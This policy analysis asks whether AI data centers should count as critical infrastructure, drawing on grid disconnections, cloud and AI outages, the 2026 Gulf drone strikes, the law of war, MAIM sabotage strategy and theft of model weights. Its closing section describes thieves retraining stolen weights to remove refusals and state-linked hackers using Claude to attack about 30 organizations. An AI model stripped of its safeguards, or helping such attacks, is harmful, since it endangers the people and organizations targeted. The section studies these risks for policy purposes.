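Data centers can endanger the grid when they suddenly stop drawing power, a risk less discussed than whether there will be enough power for them. Supply and demand must match from moment to moment, and when a large amount of demand disappears, frequency and voltage rise. If they rise too far, they can damage equipment or cause further disconnections.

On July 10, 2024, a protective device failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, causing six short voltage dips in 82 seconds. NERC's review found that some data centers' backup systems switched the building to its own power after three dips within a minute and kept it there until someone manually reconnected it. About 1,500 MW of data center demand left the grid almost at once. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards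 for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026) reports that the loss involved 60 connection points across 25 substations, and that Texas has had more than 25 smaller incidents.

The grid stayed up, but NERC (2026) acknowledged in a board paper that planning studies had not predicted such losses. The drop in the data centers' demand was as large as the output at which CIP-002 puts a power plant's shared controls in the medium class, yet no NERC standard covered data centers as users of power.

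Another drop of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on July 22, 2026. That morning, part of a conductor pulled out of its fitting on another 230 kV line in northern Virginia, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made it overheat. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a preliminary account in slides from PJM and the utility Dominion, shows that the line's protection worked properly. Data centers still disconnected in two waves. The first, of 2,970 MW, raised the voltage, which helped set off a second of 1,099 MW about a minute later. Some demand returned in between, so the net loss was about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of PJM's total demand at the time.

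*Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that sensors detected voltage disturbances from Washington to Chicago. Operators cut generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centers that had disconnected returned within half an hour. PJM found no significant effect on reliability, but one of its managers, Emanuel Bernabeu, said the data centers were disconnecting too early. PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar plants, whose equipment used to disconnect during minor disturbances.

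The backup equipment at each site worked as intended. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) argues that the danger came from so many sites responding at once. At least in the first wave, this resembles a shared-model failure more than an ordinary cascade, because separately owned buildings had similar settings and reacted alike to the same signal.

Any designation that rewards uninterrupted service creates a conflict between protecting individual data centers and protecting the grid. The safest course for one data center is to switch to its generators at the first sign of trouble, but if all of them do that, they make the grid less stable for everyone else. Oroville's operators faced a similar conflict when they tried to protect the powerhouse.

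### NERC's response

NERC set up a task force on large loads (large users of power) in August 2024. According to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), NERC published its review of the Virginia event in January 2025 and issued a formal warning to the industry that September. Replies to the warning showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centers.

On May 4, 2026, NERC issued an alert at its highest level for the third time in its 58 years, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments*. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) set out seven actions for grid planners and operators, including better simulations, tests before a data center connects, and recorders that capture how it reacts to a disturbance. Companies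 had to report on their progress, but NERC could not penalize them for failing to act.

In July, six days before the largest event, FERC ordered NERC to file binding standards by the end of the year because the matter was too urgent for "voluntary timelines". *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) describes the August drafts, which apply to data center sites that use at least 50 MW and connect at 100 kV or more. NERC had earlier proposed thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kV. The definition of a site expressly includes buildings used for "artificial intelligence training, deployment, and delivery".

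Under the drafts, a data center's owner would have to supply technical data for simulations, keep records of disturbances and obey operating instructions from grid operators. The data would include what the computers are used for, with an update at least every 13 months, much more often than the five-year reviews FEMA recommends for dams. The May alert likewise recommended a new review when a site changes purpose, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. The data required by the drafts would not show officials which hospitals or banks depended on the site.

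The proposals passed NERC's final industry ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC left out the requirement most relevant to the Virginia events, a minimum ability to stay connected through brief disturbances (ride-through). It expects to add this requirement in 2027, about three years after the first event. Since the first event, the largest sudden loss of data center demand has grown about two and a half times.

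### Texas Senate Bill 6

During a severe power shortage, grid operators tell utilities to disconnect some customers to keep the whole system from collapsing. Utilities normally try to spare hospitals and other critical customers. In the February 2021 winter storm, Texas utilities cut power to natural gas facilities that nobody had registered as critical. Gas supplies to power plants fell further, which made the shortage worse. The state later tightened its rules for identifying such facilities.

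Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, takes the opposite approach to data centers. It generally applies to sites that use at least 75 MW. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them when it has to cut power to customers. The state's grid operator can also order large sites with enough backup generation to run it or reduce their demand. The law thus lets operators cut power to large data centers before homes but does not always require it.

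Disconnecting a large data center makes sense in many cases, because it can spare thousands of homes from losing power and the data center usually has its own generators. A training run can also wait a few hours. The case is weaker for a site that serves emergency dispatchers or hospitals, unless its work can move elsewhere.

The law exempts critical gas facilities and "critical load industrial customers", which Texas rules define as industrial sites where an outage would endanger life on the premises. Few data centers would qualify, because the people an outage might harm are usually elsewhere. A federal critical infrastructure label would not by itself exempt them, but owners could cite it when asking the state for an exemption. Regulators would then have to decide whether a particular data center needed the electricity, or whether its service could continue from another state while Texas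 used the power for homes.

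## Cloud and AI service outages: what users lose and for how long

Outages of digital services can last from hours to months. A fire at a South Korean data center in September 2025 disabled some government systems for three months. The following month, a software fault at Amazon disrupted companies in many countries for most of a day, although its equipment was intact. The best-known AI service outages have lasted hours. The harm also depends on what users can do during an outage, which officials would find hard to forecast for AI.

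### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs data centers for government agencies. On the evening of September 26, 2025, workers at its headquarters in Daejeon were replacing lithium-ion backup batteries in a fifth-floor server room when one ignited. Firefighters took nearly 22 hours to put the fire out, according to The Korea Times (2025). It destroyed 384 batteries, and one worker suffered burns. Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored* reported that the gas system meant to smother fires did not work, and that firefighters limited their use of water for fear of ruining the computers.

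Officials first counted 647 systems offline. The fire had hit 96 of them directly, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*, and operators had shut down the rest as a precaution. Two weeks later the government raised the total to 709. It had been unsure of the number because the inventory software had also gone down.

People lost access to the main government website and to the identity cards on their phones. Mail deliveries suffered, families had trouble booking cremations, and companies could not use the government's procurement system. Officials had no work email and turned to private messaging apps.

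The government graded its systems by importance and prioritized the top grade. By October 9, it had restored only 27.2% of all systems, according to Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. By October 31, it had restored all 40 top-priority systems and 89% of the total. The last systems returned on December 29, and the government announced full recovery the next day, 95 days after the fire, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

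G-Drive, a storage service for officials, permanently lost its 858 terabytes of files because it had no backup. The weights of a frontier model would take up a small fraction of that space, so an AI developer could back them up cheaply. But each extra copy would give thieves another target.

When its national reporting system went down for a month, the disease control agency took urgent reports by telephone. Within a day, it also had local health offices entering other cases into a commercial online form. For the diseases the agency later compared, the form captured 3,913 cases, compared with 4,098 in the restored system. The agency did not measure whether its response to outbreaks slowed. Still, an official who knew only that the reporting system had failed would have overestimated how much information the country lost.

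### The Amazon outage in Virginia

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, rents out computing from groups of data centers that it calls regions. An outage in its northern Virginia region began shortly before midnight Pacific time on October 19, 2025, and lasted about 14 and a half hours.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Three copies of this software run independently in different parts of the region, so the others can carry on if one fails. That night one copy ran unusually slowly and replaced a current list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list in a routine cleanup. This left DynamoDB with no address, so other software could not find it even though the database still worked.

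Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in less than three hours. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and it had so many to reconnect that its attempts timed out before they finished. AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and customers could not start new virtual servers normally until the following afternoon.

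Automatic safety checks made the problem worse by treating network delays as equipment failures and taking working capacity out of service, until engineers switched off that response. Data centers caused a similar problem on the Virginia power grid when their backup systems reacted to brief voltage dips.

The DynamoDB failure disrupted many services whose users did not know they depended on it. British customers of Lloyds and Halifax had trouble banking, and the AI search service Perplexity went down. Companies that ran their call centers on AWS could not answer calls reliably, so callers heard busy tones or silence. AWS customers could not open support cases for almost three hours.

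Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies, and virtual servers that were already running stayed up. But a second region would not have helped some users of an AWS data analysis service, who could not log in anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half because the service's login check depended on Virginia.

This outage came from a fault in software shared by the buildings in Virginia. An asset-based approach would have protected the buildings, but better fences, guards or generators would not have prevented the outage.

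### Outages of AI models

AI services have many of the same weaknesses. On June 10, 2025, a routine operating system update cut off many of OpenAI's chip servers from the network. At the peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and about 25% of requests from other companies' software failed. The disruption lasted more than ten hours. OpenAI still had the chips and the models, but it could not use enough of the chips to serve everyone.

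On November 18, 2025, many people lost access to ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude at the same time. Both relied on Cloudflare, a company that filters and speeds up web traffic. A change to one of Cloudflare's databases doubled the size of a file used to detect bots, which crashed the software that read it. Cloudflare restored most traffic in about three hours and everything in about six.

The registry *AIDA* (2026) collected 8,189 reports about AI and cloud services and merged duplicates into 5,868 distinct incidents. For example, it combined 35 hourly reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot filed during one outage of its Kimi model in July 2026. The total covers many providers and is not a count of serious outages, since companies also post minor faults on their status pages.

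Outage frequency and repair time need separate measures because total downtime doesn't distinguish many short outages from one long one. A service that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. A hospital might barely notice 40 interruptions of about five minutes each, but a single 3.6-hour outage could disrupt a whole shift. Researchers in Amsterdam compared public status records in 2025 and found that ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to fix.

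Studies from inside the industry help explain the causes. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that infrastructure was the most common cause. Repair times also differed markedly from those of other cloud services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) tested finer categories on 156 serious incidents, separating infrastructure failures from failures in the inference engine, the software that runs a model on the chips. Engine failures were the largest group, at about 60%. The two results may be compatible, because the first study's broader infrastructure category could include some of the same faults. Engineers often restored service by sending requests to other machines or adding capacity.

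That remedy works only if someone notices the fault. In August and September 2025, three bugs intermittently made Claude give worse answers. During the worst hour, one bug sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a different type of request. Claude kept answering, so users could not easily tell errors caused by the bugs from its ordinary mistakes, and Anthropic took weeks to find and fix all three. Outage statistics largely omit such failures, though a hospital might find a month of slightly wrong answers worse than an hour without a model.

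### What determines the harm

Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails can switch to a rival's chatbot in a minute. An organization that has built a model into its own software first needs a contract with a second provider, permission to send that provider confidential data, and evidence that the second model handles the task well enough. If the organization arranges all this in advance, its software can switch automatically, but if it starts when the outage begins, it will probably not finish before service returns.

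Even customers who are ready to switch may find the other provider full. In a hypothetical market where three companies serve 50%, 30% and 20% of demand and each uses 80% of its capacity, the two smaller companies could take on only a quarter of the largest one's work if it failed. AI companies do not publish their spare capacity, but several already ration use at busy times. Someone would have to decide whose requests go first, and a hospital whose backup contract does not guarantee capacity could end up in the same queue as casual users.

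Two AI companies may also depend on the same third company. The Cloudflare failure affected ChatGPT and Claude together, so a customer who paid for both as a precaution might have lost both. Software that bypassed the affected websites and contacted the models directly could have been less affected. To count the real alternatives, an official needs to look at each provider's cloud, network and login systems as well as its models.

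Finally, staff may be able to do the work themselves. The Korean health offices could, because their staff already knew which cases to report and needed only a new way to send them. That ability may fade after people have relied on AI for a while. At four endoscopy centers in Poland, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centers introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% after some months with it. The study was not randomized, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, patients would be worse off during an outage than if the hospital had never bought the tool.

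### Frequent use and dependence

ARI, the advocacy group that wants AI designated as a critical sector, has collected evidence of how widely government and industry use AI. In a 2024 survey, 64% of US federal employees and 51% of state and local government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. Those numbers are probably higher now. But frequent use doesn't show that employees depend on AI, since someone who uses it every day to summarize documents could usually read them instead.

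Finance has adopted AI about as widely. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), though Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said most current uses involve limited autonomy. Banks may depend more heavily on the AI fraud-detection systems they have used for over a decade. Without them, a bank might have to delay payments or accept more fraud. But these systems are often separate from frontier models, so an outage at OpenAI or Anthropic would not necessarily affect them.

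In 2024, 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic records, for example to identify patients likely to deteriorate. Losing these predictions would be a much smaller problem than losing the records, because staff could still examine patients. Evidence that hospitals cannot function without a frontier model is lacking. It would have to come from data on canceled operations, delayed treatment or harm to patients during outages or planned exercises.

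The military appears to depend more heavily on AI. ARI cites reporting that US forces used AI tools for real-time targeting in operations in Iran. In 2026 the Pentagon made Palantir's Maven Smart System a program of record, a status that usually brings lasting funding, aiming to use it across the military's command systems. Officers could still choose targets without AI, but they would probably work more slowly, and a delay of hours could matter in a war. Outsiders can't easily judge how well units would cope without the tools, because the details are secret.

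Existing evidence therefore suggests that losing AI services would be costly and inconvenient for many organizations. It gives much less support to the claim that a short outage would have the debilitating national effect the statutory test requires. An outage that affected several developers at once and lasted weeks could have more severe effects, but none has happened so far.

### How Europe and Britain designate suppliers to finance

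Financial regulators have gone furthest in measuring dependence on technology companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets supervisors designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly. According to Walker (2026), *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, outside suppliers caused a third of the IT failures covered by the act's first annual report.

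Under DORA's criteria, supervisors consider what a large failure at the supplier would do to financial services, how important its customers are, how far they rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, explains that supervisors began with registers of financial firms' technology contracts, which show who the customers are.

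Britain has a similar regime. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury considers how many firms use the supplier and how essential the services are.

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities | The Treasury, generally on regulators' advice |
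| Cloud and software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Data centers and telecoms | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion, Orange | – |
| IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services | – |
| Financial data and technology | Bloomberg, FIS, London Stock Exchange Group's data business | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |
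| Total | 19, all in November 2025 | 9, in July and November 2026 |
| Specialist AI developers | None | None |

In the EU, one of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each supplier. It can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can charge it a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue, for up to six months. A supplier can reject a recommendation without incurring this penalty, but national regulators can order banks to stop using the service as a last resort. This threat is weakest against the suppliers banks depend on most, because the banks may have no alternative.

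The oversight teams are also small. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reported about 30 supervisors for all 19 companies. Clancy and Pielichata's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (2026) reported doubts about how much control EU regulators would have over American cloud providers, even though the list includes some of those providers' European subsidiaries.

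British suppliers must follow six general rules on matters such as managing risk and dealing openly with regulators. Tech Monitor reported that they must also test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents. The regime covers only services critical to finance. The Financial Conduct Authority's statement *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that designation differs from authorization by the regulators, and that oversight is limited to resilience. Financial firms in both systems remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

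Officials said at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for the EU list in future, but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who helps direct oversight under DORA, said AI companies had expressed interest in entering the regime. They can apply voluntarily, and might do so because banks prefer a supervised supplier.

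For now, when a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the computing supplier is designated but the model supplier is not. Regulators can ask Amazon how it would recover from another failure in Virginia, but they have no comparable power to make Anthropic explain how it would withdraw a faulty version of Claude. Google is a partial exception, since it develops frontier models and sells them through a designated cloud business.

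Registers of contracts would help officials find dependence on AI that they could not see from a data center's size or electricity use. They would still miss some of it, because a bank may buy customer service software without knowing that the vendor has switched to a different company's model, and its register will be wrong until somebody asks. The registers also cover only finance, so regulators would have no reason to count a hospital, even though it could depend on the same model as a bank.

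## The March 2026 drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. These were probably the first deliberate air attacks on data centers, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Six months after the strikes, Amazon told customers that some of their data was permanently lost. By comparison, it had recovered from a software fault in October 2025 in less than a day.

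### Damage and recovery

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, "objects" struck an Amazon data center in the UAE and started a fire, according to a company notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Firefighters shut off the building's power and generators. Drones also hit a second site in the UAE, and another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon took about a day to attribute the damage to drones. Its later notice, quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026), described structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting.

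Amazon divides each cloud region into at least three availability zones, each with its own data centers. The zones are physically separate but within 100 kilometers of one another, as Chan (2026) explains in *Iran's revenge*. The two UAE sites were in different zones, so the strikes badly impaired two of the region's three zones. The third kept running, though some of its services faltered because they relied on the other two. By March 3, at least 25 Amazon services were down and 34 more were running poorly. The affected services included rented servers, file storage and DynamoDB, the database at the center of the Virginia outage.

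Careem (ride-hailing), Talabat (food delivery) and Hubpay (payments) had outages or slow service, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon*. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank lost its contact center and its mobile app, which returned after 48 hours. The bank sent customers with urgent transactions to its branches, which IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* called impractical for workers who depend on their phones to receive wages and send money home. The bank did not give a cause for the outage, and The National's *UAE banks and financial companies operating normally, Central Bank says* (2026) noted that the fire at Amazon might not have been responsible.

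Customers recovered by moving to Amazon regions elsewhere. Careem did so overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. EnterpriseAM, a news outlet, moved its website and restored missing articles and other data by hand from its local computers. But Amazon's storage service could not reliably return files that customers had saved before the strikes, so a company without a copy elsewhere might have had no data to move.

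Some companies also needed permission to move their work abroad. Jabbour's *When data centres become targets* describes a UAE insurance platform that could not simply do so, because local rules require insurers to keep their data in the country. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the central bank gave banks short-term permission to use foreign data centers.

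Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on March 23, and a second zone failed in April, taking the whole region offline. On April 30 Amazon said restoration would take several months. In updates on September 15, it said it could not recover anything stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones, and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

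### Iran's reasons

Iran first justified the strikes by pointing to military use. Its Fars news agency reported that Iran had deliberately hit the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in enemy military and intelligence work. US forces run some of their computing on AWS, including Claude, although *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* specifies that this was the unclassified version. Neither Amazon nor the Pentagon has disclosed whether the strikes affected military work. Mark Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told a House subcommittee that the strikes had failed in their military aim while cutting off services to millions of civilians. Outsiders cannot check whether the military aim failed without knowing where the military's software ran.

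Iran's later statements focused more on retaliation. On March 31 its Revolutionary Guards named 18 technology companies as potential targets and accused the industry of helping the United States and Israel assassinate Iranians, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). Two days later the Guards claimed to have destroyed an Amazon data center in Bahrain. Bahrain's Interior Ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility, according to UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*.

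In July the Guards said they had attacked Amazon in Bahrain with cruise missiles. They called the attack a reply to a US strike on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin (Kamiar, 2026, *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*). Amazon and Bahrain had not confirmed the attack when the reports appeared, so it is unclear how much of the final damage was done in the spring.

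### What backup sites in the same region were worth

The physical damage from the Gulf strikes did less harm to users worldwide than the software fault behind the Virginia outage, which had disrupted companies in many countries. Chan described the disruption from the strikes as localized and limited, and users outside the region mostly noticed nothing.

Losing the Gulf sites did not come close to debilitating the United States, so the sites would not have met the statutory test. The harm to the UAE was much greater, but by March 5 its central bank reported that banks were operating normally. Bahrain is harder to judge, because it eventually lost every zone of its only Amazon region.

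Mike Chapple, an IT professor quoted by Chan, said that Amazon sets up its services so that losing one data center matters little. Other buildings in the same zone take over, often without users noticing. This works well against a fire or a broken cooling system, which is unlikely to affect two zones on the same day, but an enemy can deliberately attack two. Separating buildings by a few dozen kilometers offers little protection from drones that can fly hundreds of kilometers.

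Still, the nearby sites gave customers time to move. The Bahrain region did not fail completely until April, weeks after Amazon had advised customers to leave. Amazon said in September that most customers had re-established their operations elsewhere "by restoring backups or copying data that remained accessible" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). If Iran had hit every zone on March 1, only customers with backups outside the region could have recovered.

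An AI company might find such a move harder than Careem did. A ride-hailing app needs ordinary servers, which are fairly easy to rent in another region. A large AI service needs thousands of AI chips, and a company that had backed up its model's weights would still have to find chips to run the model on. Justin Copie, the head of an Amazon partner company quoted by Haranas, said that capacity for running AI models was already scarce.

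### Protection against missiles and drones

A government that designates a data center can require the owner to keep tested backups in a distant region, store spare transformers and rehearse moving its computing work to other sites. It can also approve in advance the emergency transfer of data abroad. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the choice companies face without that approval, between keeping all their data at home, where a missile may destroy it, and risking a fine for keeping a copy abroad. These measures reduce the harm from a successful attack but don't make an attack less likely to succeed.

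Owners can do little to stop a drone strike. Amazon's fences, guards and cameras are meant to keep out intruders. Even in the United States, a company's guards may not jam or shoot down drones, because the law reserves that for authorized government agencies. Brian Levine, a former cybercrime prosecutor, made much the same point about owners' limited ability to stop bombs from fighter jets in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026).

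Only a state can provide air defenses, gather intelligence about a coming attack or threaten to retaliate. Designation could help a government decide which sites to defend first. But interceptors are scarce, and the government would have to weigh a data center against air bases, power plants and desalination plants. The US government usually does not make that choice for a US company's data center abroad.

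Burying data centers is another option, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the UAE was considering it. Burial would add to construction costs that are already high. Jabbour cites a US average of about $11.7 million per megawatt, which puts a 100 MW site above $1 billion. Common estimates for an Iranian Shahed attack drone are $20,000 to $50,000. Because the drones are so much cheaper than the data centers, spreading work over distant sites will usually be better value than armoring one building. This approach suits serving more than training, which works best with the chips close together.

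### When an attack is lawful

The main rules on targets are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Iran and the United States have not ratified it, but most states accept its definition of a military objective as customary law, which also binds states that have not ratified the treaty. Under Article 52, a building is a lawful target only if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying it would bring "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

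A data center that runs an army's targeting software could meet the first condition. It might fail the second if the army could switch to another data center within minutes, so the availability of substitutes matters in the law of war much as it does in the statutory test.

Many data centers serve both armed forces and civilians. On the usual view, military use can make the whole building a military objective, although some lawyers argue that an attacker must spare the civilian part if it can hit the military part separately. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target beforehand, and must call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

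This weighing covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property. It would generally include patients who foreseeably died because a hospital lost its systems. It mostly leaves out disruption such as two days without a banking app, which the statutory test could count as economic harm if severe enough. Lawyers also disagree about data. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought data was not an "object", so deleting civilian files would not in itself count as damage to a civilian object.

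Iran's first justification was legally relevant, because military use can make a data center a lawful target. But if Iran struck the Bahrain site to find out what it was for, it had not first verified that the site was a military target. Its later justifications are weaker. The protocol forbids reprisals against civilian property, so an assassination or an attack on a nuclear plant would not make a civilian data center a lawful target. Separately, Iran needed a legal basis under the UN Charter for using any force in the UAE and Bahrain.

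Dams, dykes and nuclear power plants have stronger protection. Article 56 forbids attacking them, even when they are military objectives, if the attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. It has narrow exceptions, such as for a dam that regularly and significantly supports military operations. The article protects people from what these facilities contain, much as hazard classes do, and has no counterpart for facilities that matter because of the service they provide.

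None of these rules depends on whether a government has called a site critical. A designation made for military reasons could even hurt the owner's case. If officials designated an AI data center as a critical defense facility, as President Trump's order of May 2025 allows, an enemy would still have to show that the site made an effective contribution to military action and that attacking it offered a definite military advantage, but it could cite the designation as evidence of the contribution.

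### The UN norm on cyberattacks

A designation matters more under a UN norm that government experts agreed on in 2015 and the General Assembly endorsed. Under the norm, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, so it can designate data centers to make clear that it expects the norm to cover them.

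The norm would not have applied to Iran's drone strikes, because it covers only digital attacks. It would apply if hackers shut down the same buildings through their cooling or fire-suppression systems, which security specialists told Bloomberg Government are a neglected weakness. But the norm is voluntary and unenforceable. It also forbids only what other international law already forbids, so it adds little protection in wartime if the data center is a lawful target.

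### Whether a label deters attackers or guides them

Montgomery wants Congress to make space systems a critical infrastructure sector partly to warn adversaries that Washington "will defend them accordingly". Some witnesses at the hearing where he testified favored a separate data center sector, and his argument could apply to AI data centers too. On this view, a public label makes it harder for an attacker to claim that it misjudged a site's importance and harder for the government to ignore an attack. President Biden tried a similar warning in June 2021, when he gave Vladimir Putin a list of the 16 US sectors and told him they were off limits.

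Critics of Biden's approach replied that such a list could suggest that attacks on anything else were acceptable. A list of particular sites raises a more direct worry, because an enemy could use it to find where an attack would hurt most. In 2010 WikiLeaks published a State Department cable listing foreign sites, such as undersea cable landings and factories, whose loss could harm the United States. A department spokesman compared it to a target list for al-Qaeda.

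The evidence that designation deters attacks is weak. Montgomery's testimony describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that placed hackers inside US power, water and transport networks, all in designated sectors. This does not prove that designation was useless, since China has not used that access for large-scale destruction and nobody can observe the attacks that designation may have prevented. But a promise to defend 16 broad sectors is hard to believe for every asset in them, including minor ones like the Bowman dam.

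The Gulf strikes also weaken the claim that labeling facilities as critical infrastructure helps attackers choose targets. Iran drew up its own list of 29 technology facilities in four countries, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies as cited by Small Wars Journal (2026). It would have learned almost nothing new from a public label for the whole sector, because large data centers are easy to find and companies advertise the regions they serve. A list showing which building held a frontier model's weights or ran military software would have been much more useful to Iran, and is worth keeping secret.

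### Sabotage as a restraint on an AI race

Some strategists think it could be useful for AI projects to remain vulnerable. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state on the verge of AI dominance would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would sabotage its project first. States would expect this and hold back from a race for dominance. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centers. The paper recommends building these data centers far from cities so that an attack would endanger fewer people.

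If they are right, better defenses for training clusters could be destabilizing. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972 partly out of a similar fear. A designation meant to keep clusters running would conflict with the strategy, but rules against stealing model weights would not, since the three also want strong protection against theft. A government could in principle protect the sites that serve hospitals and leave training clusters exposed, but companies often train and serve models in the same buildings.

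Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the nuclear analogy in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on a preventive attack against a rival's research, which could itself start a war. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford doubted that states could tell how close a rival was to dominance, agree on what should trigger sabotage, or be confident that sabotage would work against a project with backups and several sites. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can tolerate some uncertainty about where the line is.

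The Gulf strikes support one premise of MAIM, that a state with fairly cheap weapons can disable data centers for months. They are weaker evidence that a state would attack a training cluster on the territory of a nuclear power, because Iran was already at war and hit sites in smaller neighboring countries. The closest parallel to MAIM was an Iranian general's threat on April 3 against OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, but he was trying to stop the United States from bombing Iranian power and desalination plants, not from building more capable AI. The strikes also did not make Amazon retreat from data centers in general. It had committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure, and in the weeks before it wrote off the Bahrain data it announced another $6 billion campus in Louisiana.

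## Theft of model weights: a harm that leaves the facility running

When a thief copies a model's weights, the data center keeps running and customers notice nothing, but someone else can now use the model without the developer's safeguards. The statutory test covers harm from the "incapacity or destruction" of an asset, and theft of the weights causes neither.

Meta had a mild version of this problem in 2023. It had shared the weights of its language model LLaMA only with approved researchers, but within about a week someone posted them on a public forum. Meta could still use the model and had lost no computing capacity, but it could no longer control who else used it.

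### Harm from a model that works

Many of a developer's safeguards run on its own servers. Software there screens requests for help with weapons or hacking, and staff can close the accounts of people who abuse the service. None of this applies to a stolen copy. The thief can also retrain the copy to stop refusing dangerous requests, which takes far less computing than training the original. Running a very large model still requires suitable chips, so a government with its own data centers could do more with the weights than most criminals.

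Customers can also do harm without stealing anything. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. Claude was running at the time, and an outage would have hindered the hackers.

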